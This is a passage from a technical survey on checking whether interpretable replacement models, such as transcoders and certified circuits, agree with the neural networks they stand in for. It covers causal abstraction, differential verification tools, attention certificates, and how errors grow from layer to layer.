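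The consequences are easiest to see with simple numbers. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose that the other features stay silent near $p$. The first three entries are then:

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.8) | (1, 1, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |

The transcoder matches the network perfectly on $p$. But when the third number falls to 0.8, the transcoder changes all three outputs, and a person reading it would wrongly conclude that the network treats the three numbers as a group. An average over the training data would hardly show the problem, since few random inputs are near $p$ without being $p$ itself.

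Olah's proposed remedy compares slopes as well as outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the example at $p$, the network's Jacobian for the three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Olah added a penalty for the difference,

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

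the sum of the squared differences between entries, which training can estimate cheaply by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. The penalty removed the feature for $p$, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

Even so, Olah doesn't want a perfect match. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian should have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. Olah regards the small ones as by-products that a replacement model need not copy. A specification might permit this difference, but Olah gives no rule for telling a by-product from a real part of the computation.

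Olah also argues that an ordinary transcoder can't depart very far from the network's computation, because it has to reproduce the network's actual state after every layer. Two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint, because a feature that reads at one layer can write to all later ones. Suppose layer 1 of a network computes an intermediate fact and layer 2 uses it to compute an answer. A cross-layer feature at layer 1 could write the answer into layer 2 directly, and the explanation would no longer show that the answer depends on the fact. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of error in a small Boolean model whose true computation was known. The transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps, and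 their behaviour still matched the model's.

Trained language models also provide some evidence. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Braun and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few features. When training rewarded only a close match to the network's final output, different training runs produced different features, and the computation took different routes through later layers. The survey's scale of claims puts preserving behaviour after a substitution at level four, and predicting what happens under conditions the explanation wasn't fitted to at level six.

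Researchers seldom know a trained network's true mechanism, so they usually can't measure this kind of error directly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. Transcoders trained on it recovered vectors whose average cosine similarity to the true ones was 52.6% higher than for sparse autoencoders. This similarity measures how well a method finds the right parts, which no comparison of outputs can measure.

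### Agreement under intervention

A way to test mechanisms in ordinary networks is to change something inside both models and see whether they respond alike. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give this idea a formal basis. They treat a network $L$ and a simpler algorithm $H$ as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. An intervention $i$ overrides some of the rules, for instance by fixing a neuron at a chosen value. An alignment assigns groups of the network's variables to variables of the algorithm. It yields a map $\tau$, which translates the network's state into the algorithm's state, and a map $\omega$, which translates interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

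$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

where $\text{Solve}$ gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and intervening on the algorithm.

Their main example takes four shapes and asks whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two. The algorithm computes $Y_1$ (is the first pair equal?), $Y_2$ (is the second pair equal?) and the answer $Z$ (do $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ agree?). Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to do the same thing, with four neurons for $Y_1$ and four for $Y_2$. An interchange intervention tests the alignment:

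1. Run the network on a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Here $Y_1$ is true and $Y_2$ is false, so the answer is false.
2. Run it on a source input whose first pair is unequal, and record the four neurons for $Y_1$.
3. Run the base input again with those four neurons set to the recorded values.

When $Y_1$ is switched to false, the algorithm answers true because both pairs are now unequal. The network passes this test if its answer also changes to true. A network that had memorised the answers would give the right output on every ordinary input, but we would have no particular reason to expect it to pass this test.

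Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and the measure becomes ordinary output agreement. Agreement under intervention is therefore the stronger requirement, and it takes more computation to check. The shape task has 81 inputs but 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. The 10,000 addition prompts that Ameisen and colleagues studied would give 100 million pairs.

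For a replacement model, a natural version adds a vector $v$ at the same layer of both models. Write $f(x; v)$ for the network's scores after this change. The claim is then

$$\forall x \in S,\ \forall v \in V: \quad \max_i \lvert f_i(x; v) - g_i(x; v) \rvert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the set of permitted changes. If $V$ contains only the zero vector, this is epsilon-equivalence. Shabalin and Piotrowski ask for much the same thing informally when they write that perturbing the replacement should have the same effect as perturbing the original. The comparison of disturbed models by Ameisen and colleagues was a test of it on samples, and the agreement was only partial.

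The choice of $V$ matters as much as the choice of $S$. Interchange interventions use only values that the network reaches on some real input. An arbitrary vector can put the network in a state that never occurs on real inputs, and it is unclear whether a replacement should have to match the network in such a state.

Anyone claiming equivalence also has to specify whether the claim concerns the average error across interventions or the largest. In Geiger and colleagues' approximate version of abstraction, the user chooses a distance between states, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the mean. They illustrate it with a model that rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them, and compare the result with the true sum rounded down in the same way. The average error is 4.5, but each individual error is either 0 or 10, depending on whether adding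 the final digits produces a carry. They note that other researchers have proposed using the maximum instead.

Equivalence can be hard to maintain under worst-case interventions. Shi and colleagues describe a method that splits a small language model's weights into components and marks the ones that don't matter on a given input. The method trains the components so that removing any combination of the unimportant ones should leave the output unchanged. But a 320-step search for exceptions still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

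### Whether two models share an interpretation

Causal abstraction requires a proposed algorithm, and for most of what a language model does, nobody has one. Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without saying what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, approximates this definition as follows:

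1. Find the parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task, and alter them at random to make variants. The variants should share the original's interpretation.
2. Record the variants' hidden vectors on a set of inputs, and measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's vectors into another's.
3. Check whether a variant of the first network is closer to a second variant of the same network than to a variant of the other network. Do the same starting from the other network.
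4. Repeat $n$ times, and let $s$ be the number of times that the variant from the same network was at least as close. The score is $1 - \lvert s/n - 1 \rvert$.

There are $2n$ comparisons. If the networks share an interpretation, which network a variant came from should make no difference, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If they don't share one, the variant from the same network nearly always wins, so $s$ is about $2n$ and the score is near 0.

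Sun and Toneva first tried this on six transformers they had hand-coded, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Each transformer decides whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs. Since all 600 models give nearly the same outputs, this is good evidence that the test detects differences that output agreement misses.

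Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

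Congruity is a statistical test and would make a weak certificate. Its result depends on whether the unimportant parts were identified correctly, on the inputs chosen, and on the restriction to linear maps. The test would probably also miss the error in Olah's example. A transcoder with a special feature for $p$ reproduces the layer's output almost perfectly on typical inputs, so the hidden vectors that the test compares would look the same.

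Sun and Toneva also prove bounds relating the distance between interpretations to the similarity of hidden vectors. The bounds assume that the two models' outputs differ by at most some $\Delta$ throughout the task, which is itself a claim of epsilon-equivalence. The bounds become loose when an interpretation is so abstract that very different networks can implement it. In the extreme case, when any alignment between a network and an algorithm is allowed, nearly any network implements any algorithm, a result that Sun and Toneva attribute to Sutter and colleagues. Any certificate about mechanisms would therefore have to specify which alignments it allows.

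### Whether matching outputs is enough

There is a good case that a certificate needs only output equivalence. Suppose someone proves that, for every input in $S$, the replacement scores a forbidden output at least 1 below its top choice. If the two models are epsilon-equivalent on $S$, the network scores that output at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ below its own top choice. This holds whatever happens inside either model. CompCert's theorem similarly lets properties proved of source code carry over to the compiled machine code.

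A check over a region also covers some interventions. If $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in a region, then the change in $f$ between any two points in the region differs from the change in $g$ by at most $2\varepsilon$. When $f$ is a single layer and $g$ is its transcoder, this bound covers every disturbance from earlier layers that keeps the layer's input inside the region. The special feature for $p$ would fail such a check at any tolerance below 0.2, with (1, 1, 0.8) as the counterexample.

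Carlini and colleagues showed that a network's outputs can reveal its mechanism. A ReLU network is linear except at inputs where a neuron switches on or off. By querying around those points, they worked out the weights one layer at a time. With about three million queries, they recovered all 100,480 parameters of an image classifier to within about $10^{-9}$. If two such networks agree on all inputs, their weights can differ in few ways beyond changes such as reordering neurons.

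However, that attack requires knowing the network's architecture, and a replacement model has a different architecture on purpose. When architectures can differ, two models can give exactly the same output on every input and still use different mechanisms, as the sorting programs show. Real checks will be much weaker than exact equality, because they will cover only a limited domain and allow some error. Many different computations can pass such a check, and they may diverge on inputs outside the domain.

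Output equivalence also does not cover changes to the replacement's features. Turning off the feature for $p$ removes three outputs, but turning off any single neuron in the network does not. Using the transcoder to decide what to edit in the network would therefore give the wrong answer, even on an input where the two models agree exactly. Claims about features need agreement under intervention and a stated alignment between the two models.

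The objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim that a network never produces a certain output on $S$. The replacement can work in any way, as long as someone can prove a small enough $\varepsilon$ over a large enough $S$.

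## Proving agreement over a region of inputs

A region of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph, contains infinitely many points, so no set of test runs can establish epsilon-equivalence over it. Neural network verifiers can sometimes prove epsilon-equivalence by analyzing the models' weights.

### One question about two networks

A verifier built for single networks can still compare two. The user joins the network $f$ and the replacement $g$ into one larger network, in which both receive the same input $x$ and a final layer subtracts one set of outputs from the other. The verifier then searches the region $S$ for an $x$ such that, for some output $i$,

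$$\lvert f_i(x) - g_i(x) \rvert > \varepsilon.$$

Any such $x$ is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running both models on it. If the verifier proves that none exists, the models are epsilon-equivalent on $S$.

If both models use only ReLU as their nonlinear function, a solver can determine exactly whether they agree over the region. Each ReLU unit has two cases, depending on the sign of its input. Once the solver fixes a case for every unit, the joined network is linear, and linear programming finds the largest output difference for that combination of cases. With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ combinations. SMT solvers can rule out many of them at once, but sometimes too many remain to check.

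No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding top-1 equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for epsilon-equivalence. A counterexample is therefore quick to confirm, but proving that none exists can take time exponential in the size of the networks. Checking a property of a single ReLU network is just as hard in this sense. Typical cases are often much easier, because most units stay in one case throughout a small region.

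### Bounds and case splits

Bound propagation is faster than exact solving but less precise. The verifier passes the whole region through the network layer by layer and computes a set that contains every possible output. If every point in this oversized set satisfies the claim, the claim is true.

For $x$ between −1 and 1, the functions $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ and $g(x) = 0.9x$ differ by at most 0.1, because $f(x) = x$. The simplest verifier tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds $f$ between −1 and 1, and it bounds $g$ between −0.9 and 0.9. These bounds prove only that the gap is at most 1.9. The result is loose because it combines $f = 1$, which occurs at $x = 1$, with $g = -0.9$, which occurs at $x = -1$.

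A better verifier remembers how each value depends on $x$. One way to do this is with a zonotope, a set in which every value is a linear formula in the inputs plus some bounded error terms. On this region,

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_1, \qquad \text{ReLU}(-x) = -\tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Subtracting gives $f(x) - g(x) = 0.1x + \tfrac14 e_1 - \tfrac14 e_2$, which is at most 0.6 in size. The dependence on $x$ now cancels almost completely, and most of what remains is the error from replacing each ReLU with a straight line.

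Splitting the region at $x = 0$ removes that error. For $x \ge 0$, the two ReLU terms are exactly $x$ and 0. For $x \le 0$, they are 0 and $-x$. In both halves $f(x) - g(x) = 0.1x$, so the verifier finds the true maximum of 0.1.

| Method | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.9 |
| Zonotope | 0.6 |
| Zonotope after a split at $x = 0$ | 0.1 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, only the last method can prove the claim. The other two are sound but would raise a false alarm. With a tolerance of 0.05, the claim is false, and $x = 1$ is a counterexample.

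Leading verifiers alternate between computing bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. One of them is α,β-CROWN, which Teuber and colleagues describe as the fastest tool in the 2024 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. A verifier can split on the sign of a single unit or cut the input region in half. Each split can double the remaining work.

### Differential verification

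When two networks have nearly the same weights, bounding them separately wastes that similarity. Differential verification runs through both networks in step and keeps a third set of bounds, on the difference between corresponding units. Suppose a layer multiplies by $W_1$ in one network and $W_2$ in the other, and that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the vectors that enter it. Then

$$W_1 h_1 - W_2 h_2 = W_1 (h_1 - h_2) + (W_1 - W_2)\, h_2.$$

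The difference between the two networks' values after a linear layer is small if the difference before it was small and the weights are similar. A ReLU doesn't enlarge the difference between its inputs $a$ and $b$ in the two networks, since $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(b)$ always lies between 0 and $a - b$.

NeuroDiff, by Paulsen and colleagues (2020), bounds each difference above and below with linear functions of the input. VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes instead.

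The gain depends on which units the method pairs. Write $g$ from the example as two neurons, $0.9\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 0.9\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Applying VeryDiff's rules by hand, without any splits, gives these bounds on the gap:

| Order of the neurons in $g$ | Separate zonotopes | Differential zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in $f$ | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Swapped | 1.05 | 3.05 |

The function $g$ is identical in both rows. In the second row, the method pairs $\text{ReLU}(x)$ in one network with $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ in the other, so it starts from a difference of $2x$ instead of 0. The result is worse than not tracking differences at all.

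Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff mostly on pairs consisting of a network and a pruned copy, one with some neurons removed. They gave every tool two minutes per claim on a single processor thread. For networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, they tested 306 claims of epsilon-equivalence with a tolerance of 0.05. VeryDiff proved 150 and refuted 153, while α,β-CROWN proved 121 and refuted 150. For networks that read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 1, VeryDiff proved 352 of 701 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 175. VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many of these digit claims with difference tracking as without it. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the digit networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. NeuroDiff's software compares only one chosen output, so Teuber and colleagues compared it with VeryDiff separately on that narrower claim. For the digit networks, VeryDiff proved 457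 of these claims and NeuroDiff proved 410.

### Claims about the top choice

Tracking differences did not help VeryDiff with top-1 equivalence and slowed it down. The lack of benefit has a general cause. Suppose the analysis shows that the gap between any two output scores differs by at most $d$ between the two networks. As with the margin rule for epsilon-equivalence, this guarantees the same choice only where $f$'s margin is larger than $d$. Top-1 equivalence must also hold at near-ties, where any $d$ above zero leaves room for the choice to change.

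Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, that $g$ makes the same choice as $f$ wherever $f$ gives its choice a probability of at least $c$. If output $i$ has probability at least $c$, then $(1-c)\,e^{f_i} \ge c\,e^{f_j}$ for every other output $j$, and so

$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) \ge \ln \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

For $c = 0.9$ the margin is at least 2.2, so any $d$ below 2.2 proves the claim. The claim relies on the original network's confidence, which is reasonable when the original is the standard of comparison.

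This weaker claim can hold over much larger regions. Teuber and colleagues tested it on small networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, over ranges of up to three standard deviations in every input. Of 1,600 claims, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Many of the rest may be false, because pruning had cut the accuracy of some of the networks from about 75% to below 40%.

For a language model, a certificate of this kind would cover the tokens that are easy to predict. With $c = 0.8$, it would cover almost none of the tokens on which Ameisen and colleagues measured 50% top-1 agreement, because their measurement excluded confident predictions.

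### Circuits with certified agreement

The published work closest to a certified replacement model concerns circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for a small subset of an image network's components that gives nearly the same output as the whole network throughout a region of inputs. They set the output of every other component to zero.

One method for finding circuits joins the full network and a candidate circuit on a shared input and passes the pair to the verifier α,β-CROWN. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, from the last layer to the first. After each removal, the verifier tries to prove that the output stays within the tolerance throughout the region. If it can't, the search restores the component. The method was compared with the same search using an ordinary test instead of a proof.

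Each circuit had to work for three correctly handled images, which came from a single class in the classification tasks. The region was the set of inputs in which every pixel is within a radius $r$ of its value in one of those images. They ran the search on at least 100 such groups for each of four tasks:

| Task | Removable components | Radius $r$ | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 |
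| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft position on a runway) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 |

A filter is a small pattern detector that a network applies across the whole image. For MNIST, Hadad and colleagues report a total of 31 neurons, but their layer sizes of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.

They then used the verifier to check whether each circuit stayed within the tolerance over its whole region:

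| Task | Average size, tested | Average size, certified | Held over region, tested | Held over region, certified | Seconds, tested | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 | 180 |

The certified circuits are only 2% to 26% larger. Their score of 100% follows from the method, which keeps only the removals that the verifier has approved. The figures for the tested circuits are more informative, since they show that most of these circuits have a counterexample very close to the images they matched. The figures exclude the 1% to 5% of groups where the verifier timed out on the tested circuit.

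However, the comparison understates what testing can do, because the test used only the three images, with no altered copies. Testing a few hundred random points in the region would have taken little compute and might have caught many of the failures, although it could not have proved that none remained.

For the three classification tasks, the certified claim is also weaker than epsilon-equivalence. The verifier compared only the score of the correct class, so the circuit could score a wrong class higher than the correct one without violating the claim. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a tolerance of 4 on all ten scores, which is full epsilon-equivalence. The certified circuits then kept 28 of the 34 neurons on average, so they were hardly simpler than the network.

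Certified circuits also grow when the input region is larger. When Hadad and colleagues increased the MNIST radius from 0.01 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from about 16 neurons to 29, and none of the tested circuits held over the whole region. Doubling the radius for TaxiNet left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. Loosening the tolerance makes the circuits smaller. On MNIST, raising it from 0.5 to 3 reduced the certified circuits from 22 neurons to 12. Certifying a small circuit therefore requires a small region, a loose tolerance, or both.

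In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the circuit's input fixed at one of the three images and let the removed components take any values they reach on inputs in a region, instead of setting them to zero. This resembles the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, except that a proof covers every source input in the region. Circuits found by setting the removed components to zero or to their average held in only 33% to 63% of cases. The certified circuits always held, but for CIFAR-10 they kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and each search took an hour and a half.

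Hadad and colleagues also examine when a circuit is as small as possible. A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck, because two components may cancel each other and be removable only together. They prove that this can't happen if the circuit's agreement with the network is monotonic, meaning that adding components back never breaks it. One way to ensure monotonicity is to certify agreement over the input region and the values of the removed components together. The region used for the removed components must contain the input region, and any mixture of the values reached there must also be allowed. Ordinary circuit tests don't guarantee monotonicity, so a circuit that passes one may fail when more of the network is added back.

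### Certificates about attention

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with much larger networks and narrower claims. In a transformer, each attention head gives every token position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often describe a head by the token it attends to most. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that this description still holds when each number in the prompt's embedding vectors, which represent its tokens, changes by up to $r$. They certify three properties: that the most-attended token stays the same, that the weight on chosen tokens stays above a threshold, and that the spread of the weights stays within a range.

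An attention score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input, so linear formulas describe it poorly. Zhang and colleagues use sets described by polynomials, which represent these products exactly. They also require the attention weights to sum to 1. Suppose bounds show that three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. These ranges alone would allow the first two to tie at 0.5, but because the weights sum to 1, the second is at most 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the first is always the largest.

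The table shows how often they could certify the most-attended token. The last column gives the share that survived a deliberate search for counterexamples, which a sound method should not exceed:

| Network and layer | Radius | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters), second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 (124 million), first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
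| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The last row took about 45 minutes per prompt. These results describe where a head attends in one network, so they don't show that two models are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues also certified GPT-2's next token over its full vocabulary, for 92% of 50 prompts at a radius of 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. Results like these could help compare two models. If each model keeps the same top choice throughout a region, and one run shows that the models agree at its centre, they agree everywhere in it.

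However, most of these results are not proofs. For anything beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier layers by a linear function around the prompt. They estimate the approximation error from sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified that GPT-2's next token would not change on two prompts, but an attack then changed it. They raised the factor for GPT-2 to 2.0 and found no further contradictions in 450 checks on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. That is reassuring, but they chose the new factor to remove known failures, and sampled points can miss the largest error. They also derive an error bound that needs no sampling, but they did not use it for these results.

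Some first-layer results are also suspect, even though they don't depend on the sampled estimate. For the weight on chosen tokens in GPT-2 at a radius of 0.005, Zhang and colleagues report that they certified 85.4% of cases but that only 44.8% survived the attack. If both figures refer to the same claim, at least 40% of all cases were certified falsely. They present the gap as a strength of the method, and elsewhere state that all their certified results are sound. These two statements can't both be right unless the figures measure different things.

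### What a small ball means for text

A small region around an image usually contains other images that a camera could have taken, but the region can be too small for that. If the GTSRB pixels run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the region contains no other 8-bit image.

The problem is much worse for text, because prompts are discrete. Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with one token changed. Their regions therefore contain exactly one prompt. Every other point in them is a vector that no sequence of tokens produces, so a certificate does not cover what happens if the user changes a word.

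Zhang and colleagues partly address this with a region built from five paraphrases of a sentence, all with the same number of tokens. It contains the five sentences and every blend of them, and is up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ball. In BERT-tiny's first layer, results for the two heads were the same in the small ball but differed in the larger region. Depending on the set of paraphrases, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases there, and the other in 0% to 57%.

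A small ball is more useful deeper in the network. The vector entering a middle layer changes with the context and with any errors from earlier layers, so a ball around it can describe disturbances that occur in practice. For claims about prompts, a finite list of prompts is a more natural domain.

### What changes for a transcoder

Neither Hadad and colleagues nor Teuber and colleagues tried to verify a transcoder. Three of its properties would make the task harder.

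The most obvious obstacle to verifying replacement models is size. The largest network in VeryDiff's tests had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights. Hadad and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with roughly 200,000 weights, taken from the 2021 verification competition. A transcoder with 100,000 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 820 million weights, and it replaces only one layer. The weight count overstates the difficulty somewhat, since a transcoder is shallow and most features stay inactive throughout a small region, but the verifier still has to prove that they stay inactive.

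A TopK transcoder's output jumps when one feature overtakes another, which limits how closely it can match the MLP it imitates. Suppose $K = 1$ and $x$ lies between 0 and 1. One feature has value $x$ and writes it to the first output, and the other has value $1 - x$ and writes it to the second. As $x$ passes 0.5, the transcoder's output jumps from about (0, 0.5) to about (0.5, 0). The MLP is continuous, so on one side of the jump or the other, some entry must be wrong by at least about 0.25. No smaller tolerance can hold on any region that includes $x = 0.5$, however good the training. In practice the jumps may be modest, because the features that swap are the weakest active ones. Where no swap occurs, the transcoder is linear, and only the MLP's nonlinear functions are left to analyze. But a large region contains a very large number of these linear pieces.

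Differential verification in its current form does not work for transcoders, because their features have no counterparts among the MLP's neurons. VeryDiff requires two networks with the same number of layers and pairs their units by position. This works for pruned copies, even after some further training, though Teuber and colleagues note that the advantage may shrink as the weights move apart. With a transcoder, pairing by position fails as it does for the swapped neurons in the example, but no reordering would fix it. A verifier would have to bound the two models separately and rely on splits.

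Some replacements would avoid this. Shabalin and Piotrowski's replacement reuses the network's own neurons, so most of its computation has an obvious counterpart in the original. The circuits of Hadad and colleagues share all their weights with the network. These replacements seem much better candidates for a certificate than transcoders, although their neurons may be harder to interpret.

### Real numbers and floating-point execution

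These proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, because representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Subtracting first gives 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on hardware that performs the operations in a different order.

Rounding affects a certificate both when the verifier calculates its bounds and when the two models run. The verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outwards, but this does not account for rounding in the models. Teuber and colleagues point out that no available equivalence checker, including their own, has a principled argument that its results hold in floating-point arithmetic. CompCert had a similar gap when its description of a processor differed from the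 real processor.

For many claims, a margin can account for rounding. If rounding changes each model's outputs by at most $\rho$, a proof with tolerance $\varepsilon$ over the real numbers gives a tolerance of $\varepsilon + 2\rho$ for the models as they run. With tolerances around 1 or 2, as in most of the experiments here, this would probably make little difference. Rounding matters more for top-1 agreement, where it can change which of two nearly tied outputs ranks first, and for TopK, where it can change which feature is active and so cause a full jump. The bound $\rho$ must also be proved for the order of operations and number format that the hardware uses.

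## Combining layer-by-layer checks into a claim about the whole model

One layer is far easier to verify than a whole network, so a natural approach is to check a replacement model one layer at a time and combine the results. Compiler researchers can combine checks this way without weakening them, and CompCert's refinement guarantee is as strong after 21 passes as after one. But when the replacement layers only approximately match the originals, a small error in one layer changes the inputs to every later layer, and those layers may enlarge it.

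### How errors grow from layer to layer

Let $B_1, \dots, B_n$ be the layers of a network and $\hat{B}_1, \dots, \hat{B}_n$ their replacements. Let $x_i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ be the hidden vectors after layer $i$ in the network and the replacement model. Both models start from the same input, so $x_0 = \hat{x}_0$. Suppose the outputs of $B_i$ and $\hat{B}_i$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$ when both are given the same vector.

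A bound on the whole model also needs a limit on how much each layer can enlarge a difference. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - y \rVert \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Let $L_i$ be the constant of $\hat{B}_i$. Comparing both models with $\hat{B}_i(x_{i-1})$, the replacement layer's output on the network's own vector, gives

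$$\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat{B}_i(\hat{x}_{i-1}) - \hat{B}_i(x_{i-1}) \rVert + \lVert \hat{B}_i(x_{i-1}) - B_i(x_{i-1}) \rVert \;\le\; L_i \lVert \hat{x}_{i-1} - x_{i-1} \rVert + \varepsilon_i.$$

The error after one layer is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1$, after two layers at most $L_2\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, and after $n$ layers at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j.$$

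Suppose every layer has an error of 0.01 and the same constant $L$:

| $L$ | Bound after 12 layers | Most layers for which the bound stays below or at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.12 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 25 |
| 2 | 40.95 | 6 |

With $L = 2$, half of the 40.95 comes from the first layer, because the other 11 layers can multiply its error by 2,048. Early layers therefore need the most accurate replacements.

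The bound is pessimistic because it allows for errors that all point the same way, in whichever direction the later layers amplify most, whereas real errors partly cancel. A proof has to cover this worst case unless someone can rule it out. Treating the unexplained parts of a network as worst-case noise weakens proofs about its accuracy in the same way.

TopK transcoders need a different version of the argument because their outputs can jump, which means they have no Lipschitz constant. Comparing both models with $B_i(\hat{x}_{i-1})$ instead gives the same formula, but with the Lipschitz constants of the original layers. The bound $\varepsilon_i$ must then hold for vectors that the replacement model produces, but researchers usually measure reconstruction error on vectors from the original network.

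### How much a transformer layer can amplify

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be any size. To see why, suppose that three tokens hold the numbers 0, $M$ and $-M$ instead of vectors, and that the attention score between two tokens is the product of their numbers. The token holding 0 gives all three equal weight, so its output is their average, which is 0. If its number rises by a tiny $\delta$, its attention shifts towards $M$, and its output rises by about $(2M^2 + 1)\delta/3$. The change is therefore amplified about 67 times for $M = 10$ and 6,667 times for $M = 100$.

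Any limit on the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that such a limit always exists in practice, because a real model has finitely many possible inputs. The constant can still be very large. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the size of the vectors and the length of the text.

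Even adding a layer's output to its input can double a difference, because if the added part returns its input, the sum is $x + x = 2x$. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced this sum with a weighted average and limited the size of the model's weights throughout training. On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 did at least as well as an ordinary baseline. On internet text, a 145-million-parameter transformer with a constant of at most 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the baseline. When they relaxed the limits until the accuracies matched, the bound on the constant rose to $10^{264}$.

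With that bound, guaranteeing an output error below 1 would require an input error smaller than any positive number a 32-bit format can represent. The true constant is probably far smaller than the bound. Computing it exactly is hard, so Newhouse and colleagues combined separate bounds for each component. The largest number they saw inside the network over 393,000 tokens was only 160.

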